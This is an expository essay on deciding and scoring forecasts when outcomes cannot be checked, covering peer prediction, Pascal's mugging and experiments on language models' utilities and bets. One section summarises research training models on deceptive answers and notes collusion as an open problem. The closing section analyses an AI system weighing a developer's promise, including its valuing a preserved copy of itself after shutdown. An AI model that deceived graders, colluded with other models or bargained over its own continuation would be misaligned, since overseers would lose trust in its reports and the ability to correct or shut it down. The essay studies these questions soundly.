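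In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a remedy called *peer prediction*. The organiser converts a geologist's report into a forecast of her colleague's report, and scores it with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts. The forecast gives a 0.3 probability that her colleague will report a sign if she reports one, and 0.05 if she reports none. Under de Finetti's squared-error rule, a geologist who has found a sign expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says so and about 0.27 if she denies it. She therefore does best by telling the truth, as long as her colleague does too.

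The organiser has to know those chances in advance. Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, removes this requirement by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. A geologist who has found a sign has evidence that signs are common, so she expects her colleagues to underestimate how many people will report one. She therefore expects an honest "yes" to earn the reward.

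Both methods collect separate answers, and somebody still has to combine them into one forecast.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that produces a combined forecast and pays people without ever using the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees every earlier forecast and posts one new forecast.
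2. After each forecast, the market stops with a small fixed probability.
3. When it stops, the organiser treats the last forecast as a stand-in for the truth, and pays earlier forecasters according to how much closer they brought the market to it.
4. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

Let q₀ be the forecast that a forecaster finds, q the one she posts and r the last one in the market. Her score is

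r × ln(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀)].

Suppose she finds the market at 0.5 and the last forecast turns out to be 0.8. If she moved the market to 0.8, she earns

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19.

If she moves it only to 0.6, she earns about 0.10, and someone who then moves it from 0.6 to 0.8 earns the other 0.09. If she overshoots to 0.95, she earns only 0.05, and if she moves it the wrong way, to 0.3, she loses 0.34.

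The organiser can also run the market by selling tickets. A $100 ticket on past life on Mars would pay $80 if the last forecast was 0.8, whether or not Mars ever had life.

A forecaster maximizes her expected score by posting the average of the final forecasts she thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. If she gives life on Mars a probability of 0.3, and everyone else is honest and better informed, that average is also 0.3. If she expected better evidence to raise her probability on average, she would already have a reason to raise it. For example, she might expect later evidence to move the forecast to 0.6 with probability 0.4 and to 0.1 with probability 0.6, which averages to 0.3.

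However, she may be able to influence the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 0.5 and the first forecaster's evidence could justify only 0.49 or 0.99, and in fact justifies 0.49. The second and last forecaster knows almost nothing. If the first forecaster posts 0.49, her score is close to zero. If she posts 0.99, the second forecaster believes her and posts about the same, so she scores about 0.64. Hiding her forecast from the second forecaster would not solve the problem, because she would then move her forecast towards what someone without her evidence would believe.

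Their solution is to score her against the last forecast only if at least k people forecast after her, because their evidence dilutes the effect of a lie. If each person's evidence points the right way 90 per cent of the time, their formula guarantees that with k = 11 a lie shifts the last forecast by no more than one percentage point on average. If the evidence is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same guarantee needs k = 45.

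The random stop keeps forecasters from knowing whether they will be among the last k. With k = 11 and a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each forecast, the market lasts for 100 forecasts on average. Each forecaster has about a one-in-ten chance of getting the flat fee, but she will probably receive a score, so an honest forecast is still her best choice.

### What the proof assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an *equilibrium*, which means that nobody can expect to gain by departing from it alone. They make these assumptions:

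- Everyone starts with the same prior probabilities, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone is rational and risk-neutral, and everyone knows this too.
- Once we fix whether the answer is yes or no, one person's evidence says nothing about another's.
- Different evidence leads to different forecasts, so people can work out what earlier forecasters saw.
- Everyone has some evidence, and nobody's evidence is close to conclusive.

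Assuming a common prior rules out the kind of disagreement that Savage thought reasoning might never resolve. If two geologists start from different priors, each may be paid according to the prior of whoever trades last. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which considers using these markets inside a larger scheme, calls the last trader "extremely powerful" and raises concerns about groups of traders with different priors.

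The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy, although a similar guarantee of honesty in ordinary prediction markets depends on it too. Geologists who all study the same rover data do not have independent evidence. If each later forecaster treats the data as new, the forecasts will become too extreme.

Honest forecasting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone posting 0.5 whatever their evidence. Someone who expects the last forecast to be 0.5 would lose about 0.22 by moving the market to 0.8, so she posts 0.5 too. Srinivasan and colleagues can't remove this second equilibrium, but they make it unattractive, because repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, whereas people expect to earn something in the honest equilibrium.

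Forecasters could also all swap the labels, posting 0.2 whenever they mean 0.8. If the market starts at 0.5, they earn exactly what they would have earned by being honest. The payments don't connect the word "yes" to life on Mars, so the market relies on forecasters reading the question in the ordinary way.

### Tests on people and language models

Srinivasan and colleagues say earlier experiments with mechanisms of this kind had mixed results, depending on details such as participants' effort and whether uninformative equilibria existed. They did not test their own market, and call this the most important next step. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money version that draws winners at random, with a probability equal to the final price. It argues that experts would share their evidence in a chat and trade as if the truth would settle the market, but the argument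 is not fully formal.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models, whose answers may be too difficult for a grader to check. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without being given a second model's answer and then with it. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An answer therefore scores well if it helps the expert predict other answers, and the scoring doesn't require the correct answer.

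Qiu and colleagues made a model with 8 billion parameters less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters, yet peer prediction worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. In another experiment, direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

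The theorems behind the method concern a model that deceives alone. If all the models tell the same lie, each lie predicts the others very well. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely to future research. Models trained on similar data might also share mistakes without colluding.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to the self-resolving market. Three small models answer a maths question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier model then trains on its own answer, with *more* weight given to answers that were poor guides to the last one. It isn't obvious why this should bring the model closer to the last answer, but the training raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of maths problems, and Feng and colleagues report that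 ordinary self-training does not explain the gains.

Both groups used questions with known answers and withheld those answers during training. They needed the answers to measure accuracy, so their results come from questions that people can check. Peer prediction may work less well where the models have little evidence or share the same misconceptions.

### A bet on what a better-informed person will say

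Tickets that a panel could settle tested only part of the agent's belief about life on Mars, and she lost nothing by reporting the rest carelessly. In the self-resolving market, her score depends on her whole belief, so she has a reason to report all of it carefully.

She is now betting on what a better-informed forecaster will say, and that forecast depends on the truth only if evidence about it reaches the forecasters. If geologists keep finding independent evidence, the forecasts will tend towards 1 if Mars had life and towards 0 if it did not. If all traces have disappeared, nobody can improve on the shared prior, so the forecasts will stay there, whether it is 0.9 or 0.2. The proof excludes this case by assuming that everyone has some evidence.

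Misleading evidence is worse than none. If every rover carries the same faulty instrument, forecasters will earn money by moving the market's forecast towards the wrong answer. A geologist who discovers the fault will lose money by correcting the forecast unless she can convince later forecasters that the fault exists.

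## Unverifiable promises of enormous payoffs

Someone who buys the Mars ticket can lose at most $25, however badly she misjudges the planet's history. But when the promised prize is vast, a probability too small to estimate reliably can determine what she should do. In the best-known case, which predates expected-utility theory, the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence because it is the best bet.

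### Pascal's wager

Wagering for God may mean believing in God or taking steps towards belief. Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, so he asked what people stand to gain and lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out his main argument as a decision table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite utilities:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
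|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is above zero, the expected utility of wagering for God is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞.

In Pascal's wager, the promised reward is infinite, so wagering for God has infinite expected utility at any positive probability that God exists, while wagering against God has only finite expected utility. Someone who gives God's existence a probability of one in a billion therefore has as much reason to wager for God as someone who gives it one half. Neither can check the promise before wagering, and if there is no afterlife, neither will ever learn that they lost.

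The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not support this calculation, because an infinite payoff breaks the continuity axiom. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, show this using three possible outcomes, which are salvation, $1 and nothing. Continuity requires that some gamble between salvation and nothing be exactly as good as $1. But a gamble with any chance of salvation above zero has infinite expected utility and is better than $1, while a gamble with zero chance is worse. A defender of Pascal can reject continuity, but then needs a reason other than the theorem to trust the expected utility formula.

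The formula also assigns infinite expected utility to strategies other than wagering outright for God. Suppose a man tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. His expected utility is ½ × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is ∞. It is also ∞ if he wagers only when a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Hájek concludes that Pascal's argument is invalid, because expected utility does not favor wagering outright over these *mixed strategies*.

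The natural reply is that a 0.9 chance of salvation must be better than a 0.1 chance. To get that result, we have to replace ∞ with an infinite quantity that shrinks when we multiply it by a fraction. But Hájek worries that such quantities also grow when we add 1 to them, whereas Pascal wrote that "Unity added to infinity adds nothing to it" and thought nothing could be better than salvation.

Another problem is that a rival god might punish people for wagering on him and reward those who don't. Both rows of the table would then contain a chance of infinite reward, and the formula would no longer favour either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, a machine that gave everyone infinite pleasure, whatever they believed, would cause the same problem. A believer can answer that her God is much more probable than these alternatives, but this answer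 works only if probabilities make a difference to infinite payoffs.

Pascal's defenders can avoid the problems with infinity by giving salvation a finite value. Hájek and Jackson point out that only finitely many people will ever consider the wager, so one of them assigns the smallest positive probability to God's existence. A large enough finite reward will persuade even that person, without violating continuity.

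### Pascal's mugging

The promise of a finite reward can come from a person instead of God. In a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2009, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, so he hands the wallet over.

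However much a woman doubts the mugger, he can promise enough to outweigh her doubt, provided that utility has no upper limit and her credence, or degree of belief, that he will deliver stays fixed as the promise grows. Let one unit be the utility of the money in her wallet. If he promises 10¹⁵ units and her credence is 10⁻¹², the promise has an expected value of 1,000 units. If her credence is only 10⁻²⁰, he can promise 10²³ units for the same expected value.

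The same difficulty arises when everyone knows the probabilities. In the *St Petersburg gamble*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 units of utility if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. As in the proof that Savage's postulates limit utility, each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Daniel Bernoulli set out to explain a version with money prizes. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, a game that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on is worth only $4. But if the prizes are e², e⁴, e⁸ dollars and so on, their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again.

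Doubts about payment also deal with the money version. An issuer with $1.1 trillion can pay prizes of up to about 2⁴⁰ dollars. If every longer run of tails pays that maximum, the expected payout is only $41. This answer does not help if we stipulate that the player will get the utilities.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a strange feature of the stipulated version. Suppose a player holds one ticket for the gamble and could swap it for another ticket on a separate series of tosses. Before anyone tosses a coin, the two tickets are equally good. Yet once her own ticket has been played, she would rather have the unplayed one, however much hers paid.

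### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that giving up expected utility does not avoid the problem, because every theory has a version of it. In their example, God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1 per cent less likely to work, and he repeats the offer 50,000 times.

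| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each swap looks like an improvement, and together they exchange a certain year for almost certain death that night. A theory has only three ways to respond:

- A *reckless* theory accepts the last ticket. For any sure payoff, however good, and any chance, however tiny, it prefers that chance of some larger finite payoff.
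- A *timid* theory rejects one of the swaps. At some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- An *intransitive* theory says that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first.

The argument does not depend on the exact numbers. If a theory is not timid, we can always make a gamble better by lowering the probability of winning slightly and raising the payoff enough. Finitely many such steps take us from certainty down to any chance above zero, and by transitivity the last gamble is better than the sure payoff.

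Recklessness leads back to Pascal's wager. Suppose a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite number of happy years is better than a guaranteed century of happy life. An infinite number of happy years is better still, so the same chance of an infinite happy life must also be better than the century. The same argument works for any nonzero chance and any finite alternative.

The 2024 blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* replies that when decision theory leads to paradox, we can do without it, as people have for most of history. But Beckstead and Thomas did not assume the expected-utility formula, so dropping it does not resolve their paradox. We would have to stop ranking such gambles altogether, and the woman would still have to decide how to answer the devil.

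### Putting a limit on utility

An agent that satisfies all of Savage's postulates has bounded utility, so it is timid. Suppose no outcome can be more than 10⁹ units better than keeping the wallet. If the woman's credence that the stranger will keep his promise is 10⁻¹², the promise is worth at most a thousandth of a unit to her, however much he offers, and she keeps her money. But if her credence were 10⁻⁶, the promise could still be worth up to 1,000 units. Savage's theorem does not determine how high the bound should be.

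An upper limit on utility has odd effects even when no probability is tiny. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life bring a person's utility almost to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas ask her to choose between two tosses of a fair coin. The first gives her 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the extra second of misery would lower her utility by more than the extra happy years would raise it, she must choose the first.

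The limit is harder to accept when the utilities measure how good the world is. If life that flourished in distant galaxies long ago has already brought the world close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty can add almost no utility. Bernoulli's rich and poor men could reasonably value a ducat differently because it does more for the poor man, but flourishing in distant galaxies does nothing for people in poverty here.

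Bounded utility does not rule out bets on very unlikely outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, utility is already near its upper bound, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, may therefore be better.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

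In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The woman could then ignore the stranger without putting any limit on utility. But the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is far above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If we ignored all of them, we would give the ten years no weight.

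Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version. We rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore those at the two extremes, except to break ties. With a threshold of 0.00001, we ignore the best outcomes whose probabilities add up to less than that, and likewise the worst. How finely we describe the outcomes no longer matters. But creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is then no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. And for any guaranteed payoff, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one is still better, although 0.000011 is barely more than the threshold.

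People's habits are a poor guide to the right threshold. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites a study in which many respondents judged an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. A surgeon who ignored that risk would permanently harm about ten of every thousand patients.

### Doubting bigger promises more

The woman can also let her credence fall as the promise grows. She has good reason to, because an honest stranger can promise only what he has, while a cheat can name any number. Savage's fourth postulate forbids beliefs about a single event to vary with the prize, but it allows this because "he will deliver 10¹⁵ units" and "he will deliver 10¹⁸ units" are different events.

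But her credence must fall fast enough to offset the larger promise. If she gives a promise of V units a credence of 1/V, its expected value is always one unit. If her credence falls only as fast as 1/√V, a promise of 10³⁰ units has an expected value of 10¹⁵ units. The probability axioms allow both patterns, because they require only that a larger payoff be no more likely than a payoff of at least the smaller amount.

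Even the faster fall in credence gives little protection against a stranger with some evidence. Suppose he performs a feat that is ten times as likely if he can keep his promise as if he can't. Her credence rises about tenfold, the expected value rises from one unit to ten, and she should hand over the wallet. If she started from 1/V² instead, she would refuse a promise of 10³⁰ units until he had performed 30 such independent feats, even if he were telling the truth. Neither starting credence helps with the devil's tickets or the St Petersburg gamble, where the chances are part of the offer.

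### Wilkinson's defence of following the expectation

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls *fanaticism*, at least where moral value is at stake. His example is a choice between two charities. Donating $2,000 to the first will certainly save one person from malaria. The second researches computers made of *positronium*, an exotic form of matter. These computers might one day run infinitely many happy minds. The universe probably doesn't have the right structure for this, and the chance that $2,000 would make the difference is tiny. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better as long as that chance is above zero.

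One objection is that nobody lives long enough for such gambles to pay off. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral choices, so a policy of maximising expected value can succeed overall even if almost every gamble fails. That works for independent gambles, but donations to research on positronium computers all depend on the same fact. If the universe has the wrong structure for such computers, every donation fails, however many people give.

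His more surprising argument concerns events that a choice cannot affect. Suppose a theory says that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving V lives is never better than saving one life for certain, however large V is. The world's total value also includes the value of everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know little about. For any given total, saving one life for certain brings the world up to it only if everything else falls short by at most one life. The gamble, if it succeeds, does so when everything else falls short by up to V lives. If we are uncertain enough about the past and V is large enough, the gamble has the better chance of reaching *every* total, which makes it hard to deny that the gamble is better.

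Yet if archaeologists discovered exactly how much value the past contained, the gamble would again not be better under the theory, whatever the amount. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to need years of digging to reach a verdict we can already predict. A theory can avoid this by letting known facts about the past change its rankings, as bounded utility can, but then ancient history affects what we should do today.

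However, the uncertainty must be very wide. With the kind of distribution Wilkinson uses, a spread of a trillion lives is enough, but far fewer people than that ever lived in the Indus Valley. He concedes that we may know enough history to rule out such wide uncertainty, but cites Christian Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about inhabited planets is wide enough for chances of at least one in a billion.

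Fanatics face a version of the same complaint. The woman with two St Petersburg tickets knows she would want to swap her own once she learned what it paid, whatever the amount, yet she has no reason to swap now. So Wilkinson's argument shows that his opponents have an uncomfortable commitment, but not that fanatics avoid it. Wilkinson defends a related argument against objections by Russell and Goodsell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. For the woman facing the stranger, bounded utility seems the least bad of these options, because it keeps Savage's axioms and because its worst consequences arise in choices about the whole universe.

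### What unverifiability adds

Enormous payoffs are paradoxical even when the promise can be checked. If a casino that everyone trusted sold a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁵ units, we would still have to decide whether it was worth a wallet. Expected utility can also be calculated without checking the outcome later, because it depends only on the utilities and probabilities at the moment of choice.

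Another problem with the stranger's promise is that nothing supports the figure of 10⁻¹². Hájek and Jackson describe another case, in which a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of people. In exchange for your wallet, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying her seems more reasonable than paying the mugger, even though snow there is extremely unlikely. This may be partly because weather records support some estimates of the chance of snow over others.

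The woman has no such record with which to correct her credence in the stranger. If she gives his promise a probability of 10⁻¹² when 10⁻⁹ would have been reasonable, she undervalues it by a factor of a thousand. If he then fails to deliver, de Finetti's squared-error penalty is 10⁻²⁴ for the first number and 10⁻¹⁸ for the second, so she learns nothing from the score. Even if she met a billion such strangers and saw what each one did, she should expect only one to deliver if 10⁻⁹ was right. By contrast, someone who lends $20 to colleagues and overestimates their honesty will find out after a few loans.

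She also has to consider what might happen if she refuses. Hájek and Jackson mention the reply that for every mugger there could be another who rewards people for turning the first one down. Suppose she assigns a credence of 10⁻¹² to receiving 10¹⁵ units if she pays and 1.1 × 10⁻¹² to receiving the same reward if she refuses. Refusing then has an expected value of 1,100 units, compared with 1,000 for paying. If she swaps the two credences, she should pay. She is unlikely ever to see evidence of which credence should be larger.

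She might use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If her range runs from 0 to 10⁻¹² and she judges the promise by the lowest probability in that range, the promise is worth nothing and she keeps the wallet. If the range starts at 10⁻³⁰, the stranger can promise 10³³ units and make handing over the wallet the better choice again, so this response works only if the range includes zero. Hájek argues that Pascal's wager likewise fails for someone whose range for God's existence includes zero. Critics reply that it is dogmatic to allow a probability of zero for something that could be true.

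Feedback would help with finite promises but may not help with infinite ones. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who must divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to produce infinite value. No such way exists, and every failed experiment makes them more confident of that. But no number of failures proves that every remaining method will fail. If any chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite good, they will keep putting nearly everything into the research.

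## How AI systems choose between gambles and promises they cannot check

Strangers rarely promise people 10¹⁵ units of utility, so people's responses to such promises are hard to study. A language model can answer thousands of questions about gambles in an afternoon, and researchers can test whether its answers fit a utility function. These tests measure how closely existing systems follow the axioms of expected utility, whether or not the threat of exploitation will push machines towards them.

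### Turning answers into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the trials.

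To get utilities from the answers, the researchers assumed that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average each time the model answers. The more often the model picks one outcome over another, the further apart their averages are, relative to the random variation. Suppose a gap of 1 means the model picks the outcome with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. If it picks a horse over a kayak that often, and a kayak over a coffee mug equally often, the gap between horse and mug is 2, and the model should pick the horse over the mug about 98 per cent of the time.

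In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted in this way correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent of those of a program that answered at random. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes.

Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on four subjects. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the remaining choices.

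### Do the utilities work for gambles?

For gambles, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" among the options. They compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was −0.874.

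That correlation shows how steadily the error falls but doesn't show how small it gets. In the paper's plot, the average errors run from roughly 0.3 to 1.0, while the fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3. An error of 0.3 hardly matters when one option is much better, but it can easily reverse a close choice.

They also used lotteries without stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, whose value depends on which Democrat wins. This is closer to Savage's problem, because the model has to supply the probabilities itself. The error again fell as capability rose, but less steadily (correlation −0.676).

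The test combines two ways of measuring gaps in utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured them by the risks an agent would take, whereas Mazeika and colleagues measured them by how consistently a model chose. An agent could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still fail the test if its random errors were unrelated to the stakes. The agreement between the two measures in larger models is therefore more interesting than the ranking alone, but we cannot tell from the remaining error which axiom, if any, the models violate.

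*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated models' attitudes to risk directly, using a gambling task with coloured boxes. One GPT model and Gemini were more averse to risk, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second OpenAI model strongly favoured it. All of them distorted probabilities more than people did. They treated likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely, and an agent that distorts known probabilities in this way is not maximising expected utility.

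There is less evidence on how models make Allais's and Ellsberg's choices. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) discusses both but tests models on the St Petersburg game, because it produces a bid that is easy to compare. A modest bid would reveal little by itself, since models are trained on text about the game and may repeat what people usually offer. The study therefore also changes the game's structure to see whether the bids change sensibly. A test with Allais's gambles would need similar variations, because a model may have been trained on text containing both the popular choices and Savage's correction of them.

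### Wording, order and the freedom to abstain

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases. Treating these answers as an even split between the two options made the fitted utilities more accurate.

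But an agent that cannot rank the two options, like the woman with job offers in Oslo and Lisbon, could give the same answers. A small increase in the amount would help distinguish the two explanations here too. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" at $3,100 and $4,000, its preferences would look incomplete. The jumps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large to show which explanation is right.

Models often decline to choose between options when they are allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depended on the circumstances. Depending on the model, they gave one of these answers to between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the questions about their stated preferences. Some of this may be caution about moral questions that leave out important details. But forcing models to choose cannot establish that their preferences are complete, because it removes the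 answers that would show they are not.

The fitted utilities are fairly stable when the wording changes. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question and relabelled the options, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated. These checks do less to support exact comparisons. The best-known result in the paper is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody offered it that trade. The researchers fitted curves of the form

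utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b

for each country and compared the curves. Suppose saving ten times as many lives adds 0.5 to utility. A gap of 0.5 between two countries' curves then becomes an exchange rate of ten to one, so an error of 0.5 could create or remove the whole effect. The question is also ambiguous. A model might take it to be asking which piece of news it would rather hear, instead of which people it would save.

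A deeper objection is to the assumption that each outcome has one utility plus random variation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that models' choices were more inconsistent than any theory of that kind allows. Fixing the prompt and the order of the options did not remove the inconsistency. Several different rankings predict the choices better than one. A company board that votes by majority can develop circular preferences in the same way. The finding is compatible with a single utility function predicting over 90 per cent of choices, because the choices it gets wrong may follow a pattern.

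### Do stated probabilities predict bets?

A model can also state a probability when asked, but its answers do not always obey the probability axioms. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from separate chats with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model gave a 50 per cent chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and a 55 per cent chance that someone else would. If these numbers were prices for tickets that pay $1, a bettor who bought one of each would lose 5 cents whoever won, which is a Dutch book. The model also gave a 3 per cent chance of at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10 per cent chance when the question asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures".

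This would be a serious fault in a bettor, but only if the model would bet at the probabilities it states. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models do. They gave nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked three questions about probability and thirteen that required a decision, then used the answers to one group to predict the answers to the other.

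Some of the decisions were bets. Suppose a bet gains r points if an event happens and loses one point if it does not. At a probability of p, the expected gain is

p × r − (1 − p),

which is above zero when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). A model that cares only about expected points should therefore accept a bet that gains two points when it thinks the event has more than a one-third chance, and a bet that gains 19 when it has more than a one-in-20 chance. Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decisions without mentioning a bet, either by stating the threshold or by saying how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

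For the most capable models, a single stated probability provided over 90 per cent of the power to predict decisions that Smolin and Wilder could get from all the model's other answers. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the correct threshold in all three versions. Weaker models often accepted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet. This could be risk aversion or just a response to the word "bet".

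Two other studies support this result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, published in December 2025, models decided whether to accept contracts whose profit depended on their success at a task. Their decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested models on medical diagnosis without assuming any particular utility function. They reasoned that if a model's stated probability reflected all its information about a patient, its decision would not help predict the diagnosis any further. The decisions did help, so the stated probabilities left out some of the models' information, but only a small amount for the strongest models.

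In Smolin and Wilder's bets, the models played for points, and the researchers knew every answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would behave the same way if it believed that something it wanted was at stake. Yamin and colleagues point out that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. Anyone trying to make a real deal with an AI system faces the same difficulty.

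### A reward the system will never confirm

Suppose a developer offers an AI system a choice between an option worth 0.3 to it for certain and a promise of a reward worth 1. The developer will deliver the reward only after the system has stopped running, and if it does not, the system gets an outcome worth 0. Let c be the system's credence that the offer is real and that the developer will keep its word. The promise has an expected utility of

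c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c,

so the system should accept if c is above 0.3 and refuse if it is below.

The value of c is the probability that the offer is real multiplied by the probability that the developer would keep its word if it were. If the system puts these at 0.6 and 0.4, c is 0.24. The system should refuse because c is below 0.3, even though each probability alone is above it.

The threshold rises if accepting could leave the system worse off than getting nothing. For example, it might have to reveal something that the developer could use against it. It also depends on how the system treats risk:

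| System | Accepts the promise if |
|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | c > 0.3 |
| Maximises expected utility, and a broken promise is worth −0.5 | c > 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.53 |
| Follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² | c² > 0.3, so c > 0.55 |
| Has a range of credences and judges by the worst case | the lowest c in the range is above 0.3 |

None of these rules requires the system to find out whether it received the reward. The Mars ticket may be impossible for any issuer to honour, but the developer can deliver the promised reward and will know whether it has, even though the system never will. The reward must be something the system values without learning that it was delivered. A person can care about what happens to her children after her death, and a system might similarly care whether the developer preserves a copy of it, or gives money to some cause, after shutting it down.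 If the system values only the experience of being rewarded, the promise is worth nothing to it.

It is hard to set c, the system's credence that developers will keep such a promise. The system could revise c after each promise if it could check whether developers kept it, but if it never learns the results, it gains no evidence about whether they keep such promises, however many it accepts.

An AI system could use the developer's record on promises it can check, but the value of that record depends on why the developer kept them. Suppose the system gives a 0.1 probability that the developer is honest, and is sure that a dishonest developer would break the promise about the reward. The system should refuse the offer. Now suppose the developer first makes two small promises that the system can check, and keeps both. If an honest developer always keeps small promises and a dishonest one keeps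 each with probability 0.5, the odds of honesty rise from 1:9 to 4:9. The system's credence that the developer is honest is then 4/13, or about 0.31, and it should accept.

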